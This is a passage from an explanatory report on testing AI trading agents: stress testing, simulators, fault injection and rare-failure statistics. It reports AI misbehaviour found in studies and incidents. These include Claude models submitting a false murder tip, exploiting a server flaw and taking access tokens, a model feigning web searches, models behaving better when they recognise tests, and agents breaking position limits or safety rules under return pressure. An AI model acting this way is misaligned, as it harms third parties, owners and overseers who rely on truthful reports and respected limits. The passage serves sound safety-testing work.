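Choosing among many versions of an agent by their test results can also make the chosen version look safer than it is. Suppose a developer writes 100 versions of the agent's prompt, each of which breaks the exposure limit in five percent of runs, and tests each version 50 times. The chance that a given version completes its tests without a violation is $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7 percent, so about eight versions should have a perfect record. If the developer releases one of them, it will still break the limit in about one run in 20. Fresh runs of the chosen version would reveal this,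 provided that the developer does not use them to choose again.

### A search that counts its own attempts

An agent that designs strategies makes the selection problem worse, because it may run dozens of backtests before its owner sees a result. In an August 2026 study, Gencay built a system to prevent both leakage and uncounted attempts, then tested how much performance remained.

The agent in this system builds a strategy by calling tools rather than writing code. The tools let it add a data feature, add a calculation, combine signals or choose how to turn them into holdings. They accept only approved features, none of which uses data from after the trading day in question. Calculations can shift data only backwards in time, and the simulator holds each position from the following day. These restrictions prevent the agent from building a strategy that uses tomorrow's price, so the system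 doesn't rely on the model to obey a prompt that forbids look-ahead.

The system also checks each tool call immediately and, if the call is invalid, returns an error that the model can correct. In this setup, 99 of 100 strategies from GPT-4.1 were valid. In a comparison run where a model wrote whole strategies without these checks, all 60 failed because they named features or settings that did not exist.

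GPT-4.1 then searched for strategies on 453 large US stocks, using data from 2017 to 2021. It had no access to prices from 2022 to 2025, which Gencay kept for the final evaluation. The simulation deducted the costs of commissions, spreads, borrowing and each order's effect on the price, and the system logged every attempt. Gencay repeated the search with Claude Sonnet 5, and ran another on 39 funds that hold shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, using data from 2007 to 2016 for the search and from 2017 to 2025 for the evaluation.

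| Strategy | Sharpe ratio during the search | Sharpe ratio afterwards | Total return afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of GPT-4.1's search, US stocks | 1.69 | 0.18 | +4.7% |
| Best of Claude Sonnet 5's search, US stocks | 0.44 | −0.33 | −29% |
| Best of the agent's search, 39 funds | 0.37 | −0.23 | −21% |
| Buy and hold, US stocks | 1.15 | 0.60 | +40.8% |
| Buy and hold, 39 funds | 0.33 | 0.71 | +108% |

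GPT-4.1's best strategy beat buy-and-hold during the search. By then the log held 102 attempts, enough that luck alone could explain a Sharpe ratio of 1.21. The strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio, which adjusts for the number of attempts, was 0.86, below the standard of 0.95. Most of its apparent performance disappeared in the years not used in the search. Five shorter searches all produced strategies that later gained between 26 and 33 percent over four years, but none had a deflated ratio near 0.95.

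Gencay also planted a strategy that used the next day's return, to test whether statistics alone would catch it. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 during the search and 51.5 in the evaluation period afterwards, and its deflated ratio was 1.00, the maximum. The correction assumes that backtests use no future data, and a strategy that still has access to such data in the evaluation period will score well there too. A tester therefore needs both the restricted tools and the count of attempts.

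The study is weaker evidence against the agent's skill than the table suggests. It takes about 11 years of data to distinguish a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 clearly from chance, so a four-year evaluation would reject many good strategies. GPT-4.1 is also an old model by now. However, the stock list consists mostly of companies that still exist, and the tools cannot stop a model from favouring a type of strategy that it has read did well after 2021. Both problems would make the agent's strategies look better than they are, which makes their failure more convincing.

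### Simulated tools and shops

Recorded prices do not include a lost reply from the broker, a shop that charges twice or a stranger's plea for money to help a sick relative. To test how an agent handles such events, testers have to build simulated tools that behave like real ones.

The quickest way to build a test environment is to have a second language model simulate the agent's tools. ToolEmu, introduced by Ruan and colleagues in 2023, made this approach well known in safety testing. The tester describes a tool in words, the agent calls it, and the second model writes a plausible response. A tester can simulate a new payment service within minutes and ask the model to invent awkward situations. However, *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) notes that such simulators make things up and lose track of the state of the simulated world. If the example agent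 buys ten shares and the simulated broker later lists twelve, the exposure calculation and the resulting test verdict will be wrong.

Executable environments keep accounts consistent because ordinary code tracks them. When the agent buys ten shares, a program deducts the cash and records the shares, and the next balance request returns those figures. The drawback is that someone must program the environment. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities* presents a way to automate this work by converting real tool servers into Python functions and testing them repeatedly. For an agent that handles money, it makes sense to keep balances, orders and prices in code and use a language model only for free text, such as a seller's messages.

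Testers can check a simulator written in code by comparing it with recorded behaviour of the real system. *MCP-Persona* (2026) did this for 14 simulated tools from the workplace app Lark, using 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. The researchers reconstructed the app's state before each interaction, loaded it into the simulator and compared the responses. Failed interactions are especially informative because a simpler simulator, tested for comparison, returned generic error messages where the real app gave specific codes. An agent that retries after a "timeout" but stops after "insufficient funds" would behave differently in the simpler simulator than in the real app.

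Researchers usually test emulated tools by checking whether a judge can tell them from real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's employees. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools, and a judge based on the same model had to pick the real continuation of each session over a simulated one. At first, the judge chose the simulated one in only 11.6 percent of pairs. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

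A broker could supply similar material from its logs. But passing the judge would not be enough, because an invented quote of $41.20 looks as real as the true quote of $38.75 and would give the wrong exposure.

### Forecasts checked against real use

A more demanding test is to predict how often an agent will fail and compare the prediction with its failure rate after release. Williams and colleagues did this for ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in these replies, then did the same for real conversations after the new model's release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

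The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 84 percent of misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half. In the categories that allowed a comparison, it was correct 92 percent of the time, against 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. However, its predictions of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 re-answer conversations from its own release. The model and conversations matched those in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the test environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect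 copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

A broker could run the same check before trusting its simulator. It would replay the current agent on that agent's past sessions, without executing its orders, and compare the rate of rule violations with the recorded rate. The method covers only the next reply, because once a new agent places a different order from the old one, the rest of the recorded day no longer matches the new agent's account.

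Realism also matters because models can recognise a test and may behave better in one. Given complete transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 percent of runs from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The rate for the continued conversations was close to that for real ones.

Tests also differ from real use when the users are simulated. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared people with language models that played customers. One percent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's, and 49 percent were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's. Some simulated customers also gave more order numbers and other details than people do, so the agent rarely had to work out what they meant. A shopping agent that passes tests with such customers may still buy the wrong item when a real customer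 makes a vague request such as "the blue one again".

Language can also cause errors when the agent fills in an order form. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that understand a request in another language and choose the right tool, but write the values in the user's language, which the tool can't process. In German, for example, "2.000" means two thousand. A lenient simulator might accept it, while a real broker might reject the order or read it as two.

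### Paper accounts and small live accounts

A paper account removes leakage, since the agent cannot have seen news that hasn't been published yet. It also exposes the agent to the delays and gaps in real data feeds. But a developer who changes the prompt after a bad day cannot rerun that day with the new version, and Wang notes that two agents are comparable only if they traded on the same days.

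Paper trading also produces few orders. In three months, or about 63 trading days, the example agent places at most 315. If one order in a thousand goes wrong, a trial of 315 orders has a 73 percent chance of showing no errors.

Fills are the least realistic part of a paper account, which usually assumes that the agent can trade at or near the quoted price without its order affecting that price. This is reasonable for $2,000 of a large company's shares but badly wrong for a thinly traded asset. The stranger who sold Lobstar Wilde's tokens, for example, could not sell them near the quoted price.

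A small live account replaces the assumed fills with real ones and shows what the broker does with a rejected or partly filled order. It also limits losses, at least while the agent can only buy shares with the money it has. But a smaller account changes what the agent can do. If the owner starts with $1,000 and scales every limit down by a factor of 20, the maximum loss on options falls from $1,000 to $50. That rules out the option spread from the earlier example, which can lose $400, so a month without errors would not show how the agent handles options. Keeping the original limits would allow the spread but put 40 percent of the account at risk in one trade.

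### Why a market has no test track

Developers of self-driving cars also rely on simulators, but they can check them more reliably than developers of trading agents can, because physics determines how a car brakes. At 50 kilometres an hour on dry asphalt, a car needs roughly 12 metres to stop, so if a simulated car stops in eight, the simulator is wrong. Engineers can repeat the manoeuvre on a test track with the same car, speed and surface, and regulators ask for this kind of evidence before they trust simulated results. Other drivers and pedestrians are harder to model, but they still cannot appear from nowhere or stop instantly.

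No scientific law predicts how far a share price should fall after bad news, and nobody can repeat a crash to check whether a simulator reproduced it correctly. Past crashes provide only a partial check because each had different causes and a different mix of traders. A simulated copy of an online shop can also become inaccurate overnight if the shop redesigns its checkout.

A tester can strictly check some parts of a financial test environment against fixed references. Cash and holdings must add up after every order, an option's payoff follows from its contract, and a broker's rules for rejecting orders are written down. The prices, messages and human reactions are assumptions, so it is better to run the agent under several versions of them than to refine one.

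### When a test does harm

A test can do more damage as it gets closer to real use. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Several of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out as an exercise. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip written as if by a witness. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police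 on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to*.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several others:

- A research model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident.
- Haiku 4.5, told to stop before the final submission, submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page.
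- Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's online analysis tool, found a security flaw in the server and used it to run the calculation anyway.
- Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to reach data that normally costs money.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The second case would have been more serious if a payment card had been attached. Testers of shopping agents may also tell the agent to go through the checkout and stop before paying, but if the checkout has one page fewer than expected, the agent buys something by mistake. A card with a limit of zero prevents this.

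Anthropic had already restricted some tests after more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It stopped all such evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing the transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, added later, that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the tool call runs. After the October findings, the company suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Its new safeguards blocked every reported case when tested, but this is weak evidence that they would block new ones.

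The suspension makes testing less realistic. Public benchmarks for web search normally run on the live internet, and Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Many of the reported cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, and an offline copy with missing pages or broken forms makes more tasks impossible. If an agent then looks for a workaround, testers have to work out whether it would have done the same on the real site.

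## Searching for failures

Even in a realistic test environment, someone has to decide what goes wrong. The simplest approach is a fixed list of disturbances, such as a stale quote or a lost reply from the broker. The tester runs the agent against each one, and again after every software change. But the list contains only disturbances its writer thought of, and the tester usually tries them one at a time.

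Suppose the example agent holds 25 shares of a stock whose price has just jumped from $40 to $50. It decides to buy another $1,200 worth with a market order, which the broker fills at the current price. If the agent sees a stale quote of $40, it orders 30 shares instead of 24. If it resends the order after a lost reply, it buys twice. The table shows how these errors affect exposure, which has a limit of $4,000, and the robustness value, which is the margin to that limit.

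| What goes wrong | Shares bought | Exposure | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | $2,450 | $1,550 |
| Stale quote | 30 | $2,750 | $1,250 |
| Lost reply, order sent twice | 48 | $3,650 | $350 |
| Both | 60 | $4,250 | −$250 |

An agent can pass when it faces each fault separately and still break a limit when the faults occur together. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since 20 possible disturbances at each of ten steps give about ten trillion sequences. Random testing is also slow, because a combination with a 1 in 50,000 chance of occurring in each run takes 50,000 runs on average to appear. *CART* (2026) tested language-model agents by replaying a fixed list of prompts and by running an adaptive search. The fixed list produced almost no failures, while the search found many in every model.

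### Falsification

Falsification turns the search into an optimisation problem. The tester looks for the disturbance sequence $x$ that makes the robustness value $\rho$ as low as possible:

$$\min_x \; \rho\bigl(f(x), \psi\bigr).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the resulting trajectory and $\psi$ is the safety requirement. Any sequence that brings $\rho$ below zero is a failure. In the example, a search might try the stale quote and get $1,250, then try the lost reply and get $350. The second result is closer to a failure, so the search keeps the lost reply, varies the rest of the day and soon adds the stale quote. Simulated annealing, a common algorithm, makes random changes to the current sequence and occasionally accepts a worse one so that it can escape local minima.

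Corso and colleagues describe an alternative to rescaling the margins when requirements are measured in different units. The search keeps a separate robustness value for each variable, and a second algorithm selects which value to reduce next.

A harder problem is that a search free to choose any disturbance will often find absurd ones. If the share price doubles within a minute of an ordinary purchase, the agent's exposure rises from $2,450 to $4,900 and breaks the limit, but the developer learns little from it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example from driving, where an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane too late for anyone to react.

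### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of the deepest one. It treats the search as a series of decisions by an adversary, a program that controls the environment. At each step $t$, the adversary chooses a disturbance $x_t$, and the simulator works out how the environment and the system under test respond. The simulator then returns the probability of that disturbance in the current state $s_t$, and reports whether the run has failed. At the end of a run without a failure, it also reports the miss distance $d$, which measures how close the run came to failing. The adversary's reward is

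$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one,} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed reward for reaching any failure. The logarithms give the adversary more reward for likelier disturbances. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most probable failing run.

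The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the method, explains that a flat penalty would penalize a near miss as much as an uneventful run. The search would then be little better than random testing.

The example agent could fail in at least two ways. The first is the combination above, in which a quote is stale in one run in 1,000 and a duplicated retry follows in one in 50 of those runs. In the second, the agent misreads a unit and takes the maximum loss on an option spread to be $15, when it is $15 per share, or $1,500 for a contract of 100 shares. This happens in one run in 10,000, and in one in 20 of those runs the agent also misses its check of the account's maximum loss, which must stay below $1,000. The misreading and the missed check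 are the agent's own random errors, but the search can treat them like disturbances if the tester can estimate how often they occur.

| Failure | Probability | Sum of natural logarithms | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale quote, then duplicated retry | 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1 in 50,000 | −6.91 − 3.91 = −10.82 | −$250 |
| Misread unit, then missed check | 1/10,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 200,000 | −9.21 − 3.00 = −12.21 | −$500 |

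Adaptive stress testing should report the stale quote first, because its reward of −10.82 is the higher of the two and it is four times as likely as the misread unit. Falsification would report the misread unit first, because it breaks its limit by more. If 150,000 accounts each completed one run a day, the stale quote would cause an average of three failures a day and the misread unit an average of 0.75.

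The penalty for runs without a failure has to be large enough to keep near misses from scoring better than failures. Suppose that $R_E$ is zero and the miss distance is the margin in dollars. An ordinary day that ends $5 inside the limit would score about −5, better than either failure, and the search would favor near misses. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) avoids this by adding a large fixed penalty to every run that ends without a failure. With a penalty of 1,000, even the misread-unit failure scores far better than the near miss.

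The reward does not depend on how bad a failure is. If the misread unit costs the owner more than four times as much as the stale quote, it causes the larger average loss despite being rarer. A tester can run a separate search for each requirement, so that a common small breach does not keep the search from finding a rare ruinous one.

Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other failing sequence. The agent's total failure probability can be higher. For example, a thousand different sequences, each with a probability of one in a million, would together cause a failure in about one run in 1,000. Estimating that total requires other methods, such as importance sampling.

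### How the search chooses disturbances

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play the board game Go. Each branch of the tree is a disturbance, and each path from the root is the beginning of a run. At a point $s$ that it has visited before, the search follows the disturbance $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$

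$Q(s,x)$ is the average reward from choosing $x$ at that point. $N(s)$ counts the visits to the point, $N(s,x)$ counts how often the search chose $x$ there, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for disturbances that the search has rarely tried, so the search does not use all its runs on one promising branch. When the search reaches a new point, it completes the run with random disturbances and uses the result to update the averages along the path.

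Since the number of possible disturbances is practically unlimited, the search also needs a rule for when to add new ones. Lee and colleagues let it add a disturbance at a point $s$ whenever that point has fewer than $0.5\,N(s)^{0.85}$ disturbances, where $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited $s$. That allows about 25 disturbances after 100 visits, so the search can try most of them several times.

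The aircraft system under test was a sealed program with a hidden internal state, so the search could not save that state and restore it later. Instead, the search chose the random number seeds that determine the simulator's disturbances. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to any point by replaying the seeds that led there, and a developer can replay the failure.

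Reinforcement learning can also train a neural network to choose disturbances from the state of the simulator. In one example from Koren and colleagues, the network controls both a pedestrian at a crossing and the errors in a car's sensors. A heuristic based on the final distance between car and pedestrian leads the network to move the pedestrian close to the car early in training, which makes collisions easier to find. Koren and colleagues warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. It can also settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

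### Results on ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, to replace an older system called TCAS. Both tell pilots to climb or descend, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. In about six million simulated encounters, ACAS X had 1.7 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 2.2 for TCAS. A near mid-air collision is a breach of the 500-foot and 100-foot separation rule described earlier.

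Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to find out how the remaining failures happen. They took 100 encounters between two aircraft from a model based on US radar data and simulated each one 2,000 times. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction, and it found near collisions in 18 of the encounters. It also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft, each simulated 1,000 times. Ordinary random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a conflict and the search then steered them towards one, so the 18 percent is not a collision rate.

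Most of the failures had several causes. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so one pilot began to climb from below the other. Both aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time to recover. With three aircraft, the search found a deadlock. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction, which did not separate them. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

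The ranking of failures also depended on the model of pilot behaviour. Some near collisions involved a pilot who suddenly climbed or descended steeply towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues judge these to be even rarer in reality than in the model, because real pilots get an earlier traffic alert that the simulator did not include.

A variant of the method compares two systems by running both with the same seeds and rewarding the search when one fails and the other does not. In 2,700 encounters, the search found 28 runs in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and 39 with the reverse result. These counts are weaker evidence about safety than the collision rates, but each of the 28 runs shows the developers a case where the new system does worse. The results formed part of the certification case for ACAS X, which the US aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. A tester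 could use the same comparison before giving the example agent a new model or prompt.

### What changes for language-model agents

Disturbances to an aircraft can be described with numbers, so a search can adjust them slightly, for example by making a turn sharper. Disturbances to a language-model agent are mostly messages, web pages and tool results, which have no obvious numerical scale. Testers therefore often use another language model to write variations. *ProbeLLM* (2026) combines this with tree search. Each point in the tree is a test question, and the search returns to questions whose variants often cause errors and to those it has rarely explored. It uses only questions with a known correct answer, so each response can be clearly marked right or wrong.

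A simulator can also supply some of the missing scales. *DeepStress* (2026) tests search agents by making the documents they find less trustworthy, relevant or accurate. A tester could vary the news reports given to the example agent in the same way.

The probabilities are a bigger problem, because there is no agreed model of how likely a given text is. A language model can calculate only the probability of a message's exact wording, and every added word lowers it. If each word has a one-in-ten chance, a ten-word message has a probability of $10^{-10}$ and a 50-word message has a probability of $10^{-50}$. Adaptive stress testing would then favour short messages, however common longer ones are in practice.

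A workable compromise gives probabilities to kinds of events instead of texts. A broker's logs show how often quotes go stale and replies get lost, and the search can choose any details within each kind. This does not work for deliberate attacks, because an attacker will repeat whatever succeeds. Falsification suits attacks better because it needs no probabilities, but its results do not show how often an attack will happen. *CART* likewise presents its failure counts as a guide to which weaknesses to fix first, not as an estimate of how common they are.

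The agent's randomness also makes failures hard to reproduce. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran the same models twice on the same tasks with nothing going wrong, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Replaying the simulator's seeds does not help if the model's provider offers no way to hold the model's random choices constant. If a disturbance sequence causes a failure in a tenth of runs, a single run has a 90 percent chance of missing it, and ten runs have a 35 percent chance. The search therefore has to repeat promising sequences and multiply each sequence's probability by the share of its runs that failed.

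Repeating runs costs money because each run makes many calls to a language model. The search on two-aircraft encounters took 200,000 simulations. At an assumed ten cents per run, 200,000 runs of a trading agent would cost $20,000, and running each one ten times would cost $200,000. A tester can save some of this money by storing the conversation and the simulated account partway through a run and trying different continuations from there.

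### Injecting tool faults

Fault injection is narrower and requires fewer resources. The tester makes a component fail on purpose and observes how the rest of the system responds. To test an agent, the tester usually changes the result of a tool call.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) disabled the first suitable tool that an agent tried. The agent received a clear error message, and all 830 tasks had another solution. Even so, the share of tasks solved fell by 36 to 45 percent. GPT-4o's share fell from 60.5 to 38.4 percent. The agents had to search among 4,450 tools, and most of the remaining failures occurred because they never found the right one. The models are now old, and for one of them the effect was much smaller when it had only a few tools to choose from.

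An agent that handles money should not always try to work around a problem. If its order tool stops working, the example agent should probably stop and tell the owner. A test that rewards only finished tasks would count stopping as a failure.

Kraishan's comparison, from October 2026, measured separately whether agents noticed a fault and whether they recovered from it. It used 24 tasks in simulated environments, including a travel-booking service and a trading interface. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error, while the fourth returned a plausible wrong value with no error, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 percent. Six models completed 1,920 runs, each with at most one injected fault. A language model then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem.

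| Tool result | Agent treated it as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool missing | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Parameter renamed | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Overall, the agents reported 91.3 percent of explicit errors but only 58.8 percent of silent ones. They may have caught some of the silent errors by chance, because they also reported problems with 26.8 percent of correct results. An agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it. The judge agreed with a human on 86 percent of cases.

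Instructing two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every tool result made no difference to how often they detected silent faults (60.6 percent without the instruction, 59.6 percent with it). Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard versions of the same models. They changed their next action more often, but recovered about equally often.

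The wrong values had little effect on the final state because, as Kraishan explains, an agent often only reads such a value, so the error affects its report but not its actions. A trading agent, however, uses a quote to decide how much to buy, as in the earlier example where a stale price led to an order for 30 shares instead of 24. The agents also called the same tool at least three times in a row after up to 22.2 percent of faults, usually with changed inputs. A trading agent that repeats an order this way can buy the same shares three times, whereas repeating a search is harmless.

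### Pressure from a return target

Agents can also fail when every tool works and nobody attacks them, because their goal conflicts with a rule. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduces EconSafeBench, a set of 828 test cases for measuring such failures. The cases cover portfolio management, market making, financial advice and credit, hiring, and online platforms. The possible violations are breaking a numerical rule, deceiving someone, discriminating, and misusing private data.

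The same decision appears under three kinds of pressure. In some cases the agent has only a performance target, in others the user asks it to break the rule, and in the rest a third party, such as a manager or client, pushes it to break the rule. Code checks most of the agent's actions against a limit, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges the violations that depend on wording.

All eight models broke rules. The violation rate was 8.5 percent for GLM-5, 10.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and between 24.2 and 28.8 percent for most of the others. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had the highest rate, 40.6 percent. These rates leave out cases in which the agent took no action, which matters for GLM-5 because it often did nothing. In one group of cases about omitted disclosures, it failed to act 92 percent of the time. Violations there made up 33 percent of the actions it took, but only 6 percent of all cases.

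Position limits cap how much of a portfolio may go into one asset. EconSafeBench gives 20 percent as an example, which matches the example agent's limit of $4,000 on a $20,000 account.

| Model | Return target only | User asks for a breach | Third party pushes for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6% | 0% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 38% |
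| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 17% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 0% | 81% |

All eight models refused when the user asked them outright to exceed the limit. When given only a return target, GPT-5.4-mini exceeded it in 92 percent of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 94 percent. A tester who checked only whether the agent refuses bad requests would have passed both models. The behavior probably differs because an explicit request draws attention to the rule, while a return target makes an oversized purchase look like ordinary good work.

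This pattern does not hold for every rule. When users asked for a wage below the legal minimum, the models complied in 44 to 100 percent of cases, but they rarely offered one unprompted. The position-limit figures come from only about 16 cases for each kind of pressure, and each model ran each case three times. That is enough to show that GPT-5.4-mini has a serious problem, but not to distinguish a 2 percent rate from a 6 percent rate.

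Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 consecutive periods with a memory of earlier ones. The performance target rose every ten periods, while a control group kept the original target. In portfolio management, no model broke the limit in the first ten periods. The average violation rate then rose to 87.5 percent in the next ten and 84.0 percent in the last ten. The control group's rate stayed at zero, so the higher target caused the violations.

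A short test can greatly underestimate how often a model breaks rules. GPT-5.4 broke a rule in 0.3 percent of the single portfolio cases, but broke one in every action it took after the target first rose. Seven of the eight models went from full compliance to at least 90 percent violations in one step, so a monitor that looks for a gradual increase would have given no warning. In the hiring scenario, meeting the last target required paying a wage below the legal minimum. Five models did so at least some of the time, while GPT-5.4, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-5 never did.

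The higher portfolio targets were impossible to reach without breaking the limit, so the experiment mainly shows what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly. Owners can easily create this situation by asking for a return that the market does not offer. A tester of the example agent should raise the owner's target in steps and run a control with a fixed target. The exact rates probably do not apply to current agents, because none of the eight models was among the newest when the results appeared in November 2026, and the test included no Claude model.

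*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) reports a similar effect outside finance, also with older models. In one task, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane. After it found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, it booked a flight "as an exception". It refused to book a flight when the task was not urgent.

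Across all tasks, the share of safety rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71 to 55 percent under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 61 to 69 percent. GPT-4o's success rate rose partly because the scoring counted a task as successful even if the agent broke a rule to complete it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of rules followed fell from 69 to 47 percent, and the success rate also fell. Asking GPT-4o to review its plan for violations before acting did not help, and it followed 53 percent of the rules.

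## Estimating how often rare failures occur

Adaptive stress testing does not measure an agent's total failure rate. The direct way to measure it is to run the agent many times and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count is usually zero, but that doesn't mean the rate is zero.

### Counting clean orders

Suppose each order goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ orders all go well is then $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below five percent, a clean record would be a surprise, so the tester can reject that value of $p$. The highest value that remains solves

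$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent completes n orders without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 failure-free orders, the rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million failure-free orders, or 2,400 years for an agent that places 1,250 orders a year. If one order fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

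If one order in a million is bad, an agent that places five orders each trading day would take 800 years on average to place its first bad one. But 100,000 such agents would together place 500,000 orders a day, including a bad one about every two trading days.

Some published safety results are based on much smaller counts. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an evaluation that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 930. In their own experiment, they compared a coding model before and after security training. Two thousand runs of each version typically produced no failures, so they could not tell whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that it had.

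After release, a broker with 100,000 agents would collect three million orders in six trading days, but those orders would not be independent. If the agents fail only when an exchange halts trading, six days without a halt will reveal no failures, however many orders the agents place. Customers also bear the risk while the broker gathers the evidence. A new model or prompt restarts the count unless the broker can show that the change does not affect the failure rate.

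### The driving precedent

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for self-driving cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20 percent better than people would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

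Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. Human drivers would average about 2.4 deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's first threshold. At the human rate in their report, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same distance would produce about 170 injuries. Waymo's mileage is therefore good evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths.

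Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes and traffic volumes from the areas where it operates. It adjusts the benchmark for the types of road and the parts of each city where its cars drive, and for unreported injury crashes. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Waymo's researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than the benchmark.

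Critics point out that the correction for unreported crashes is an estimate. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so beating it does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo chooses its cities and can suspend service in bad weather. It has also changed its software many times, so no single version drove all 220 million miles. These factors make the size of the advantage uncertain, but their effects would have to be very large to explain all of it.

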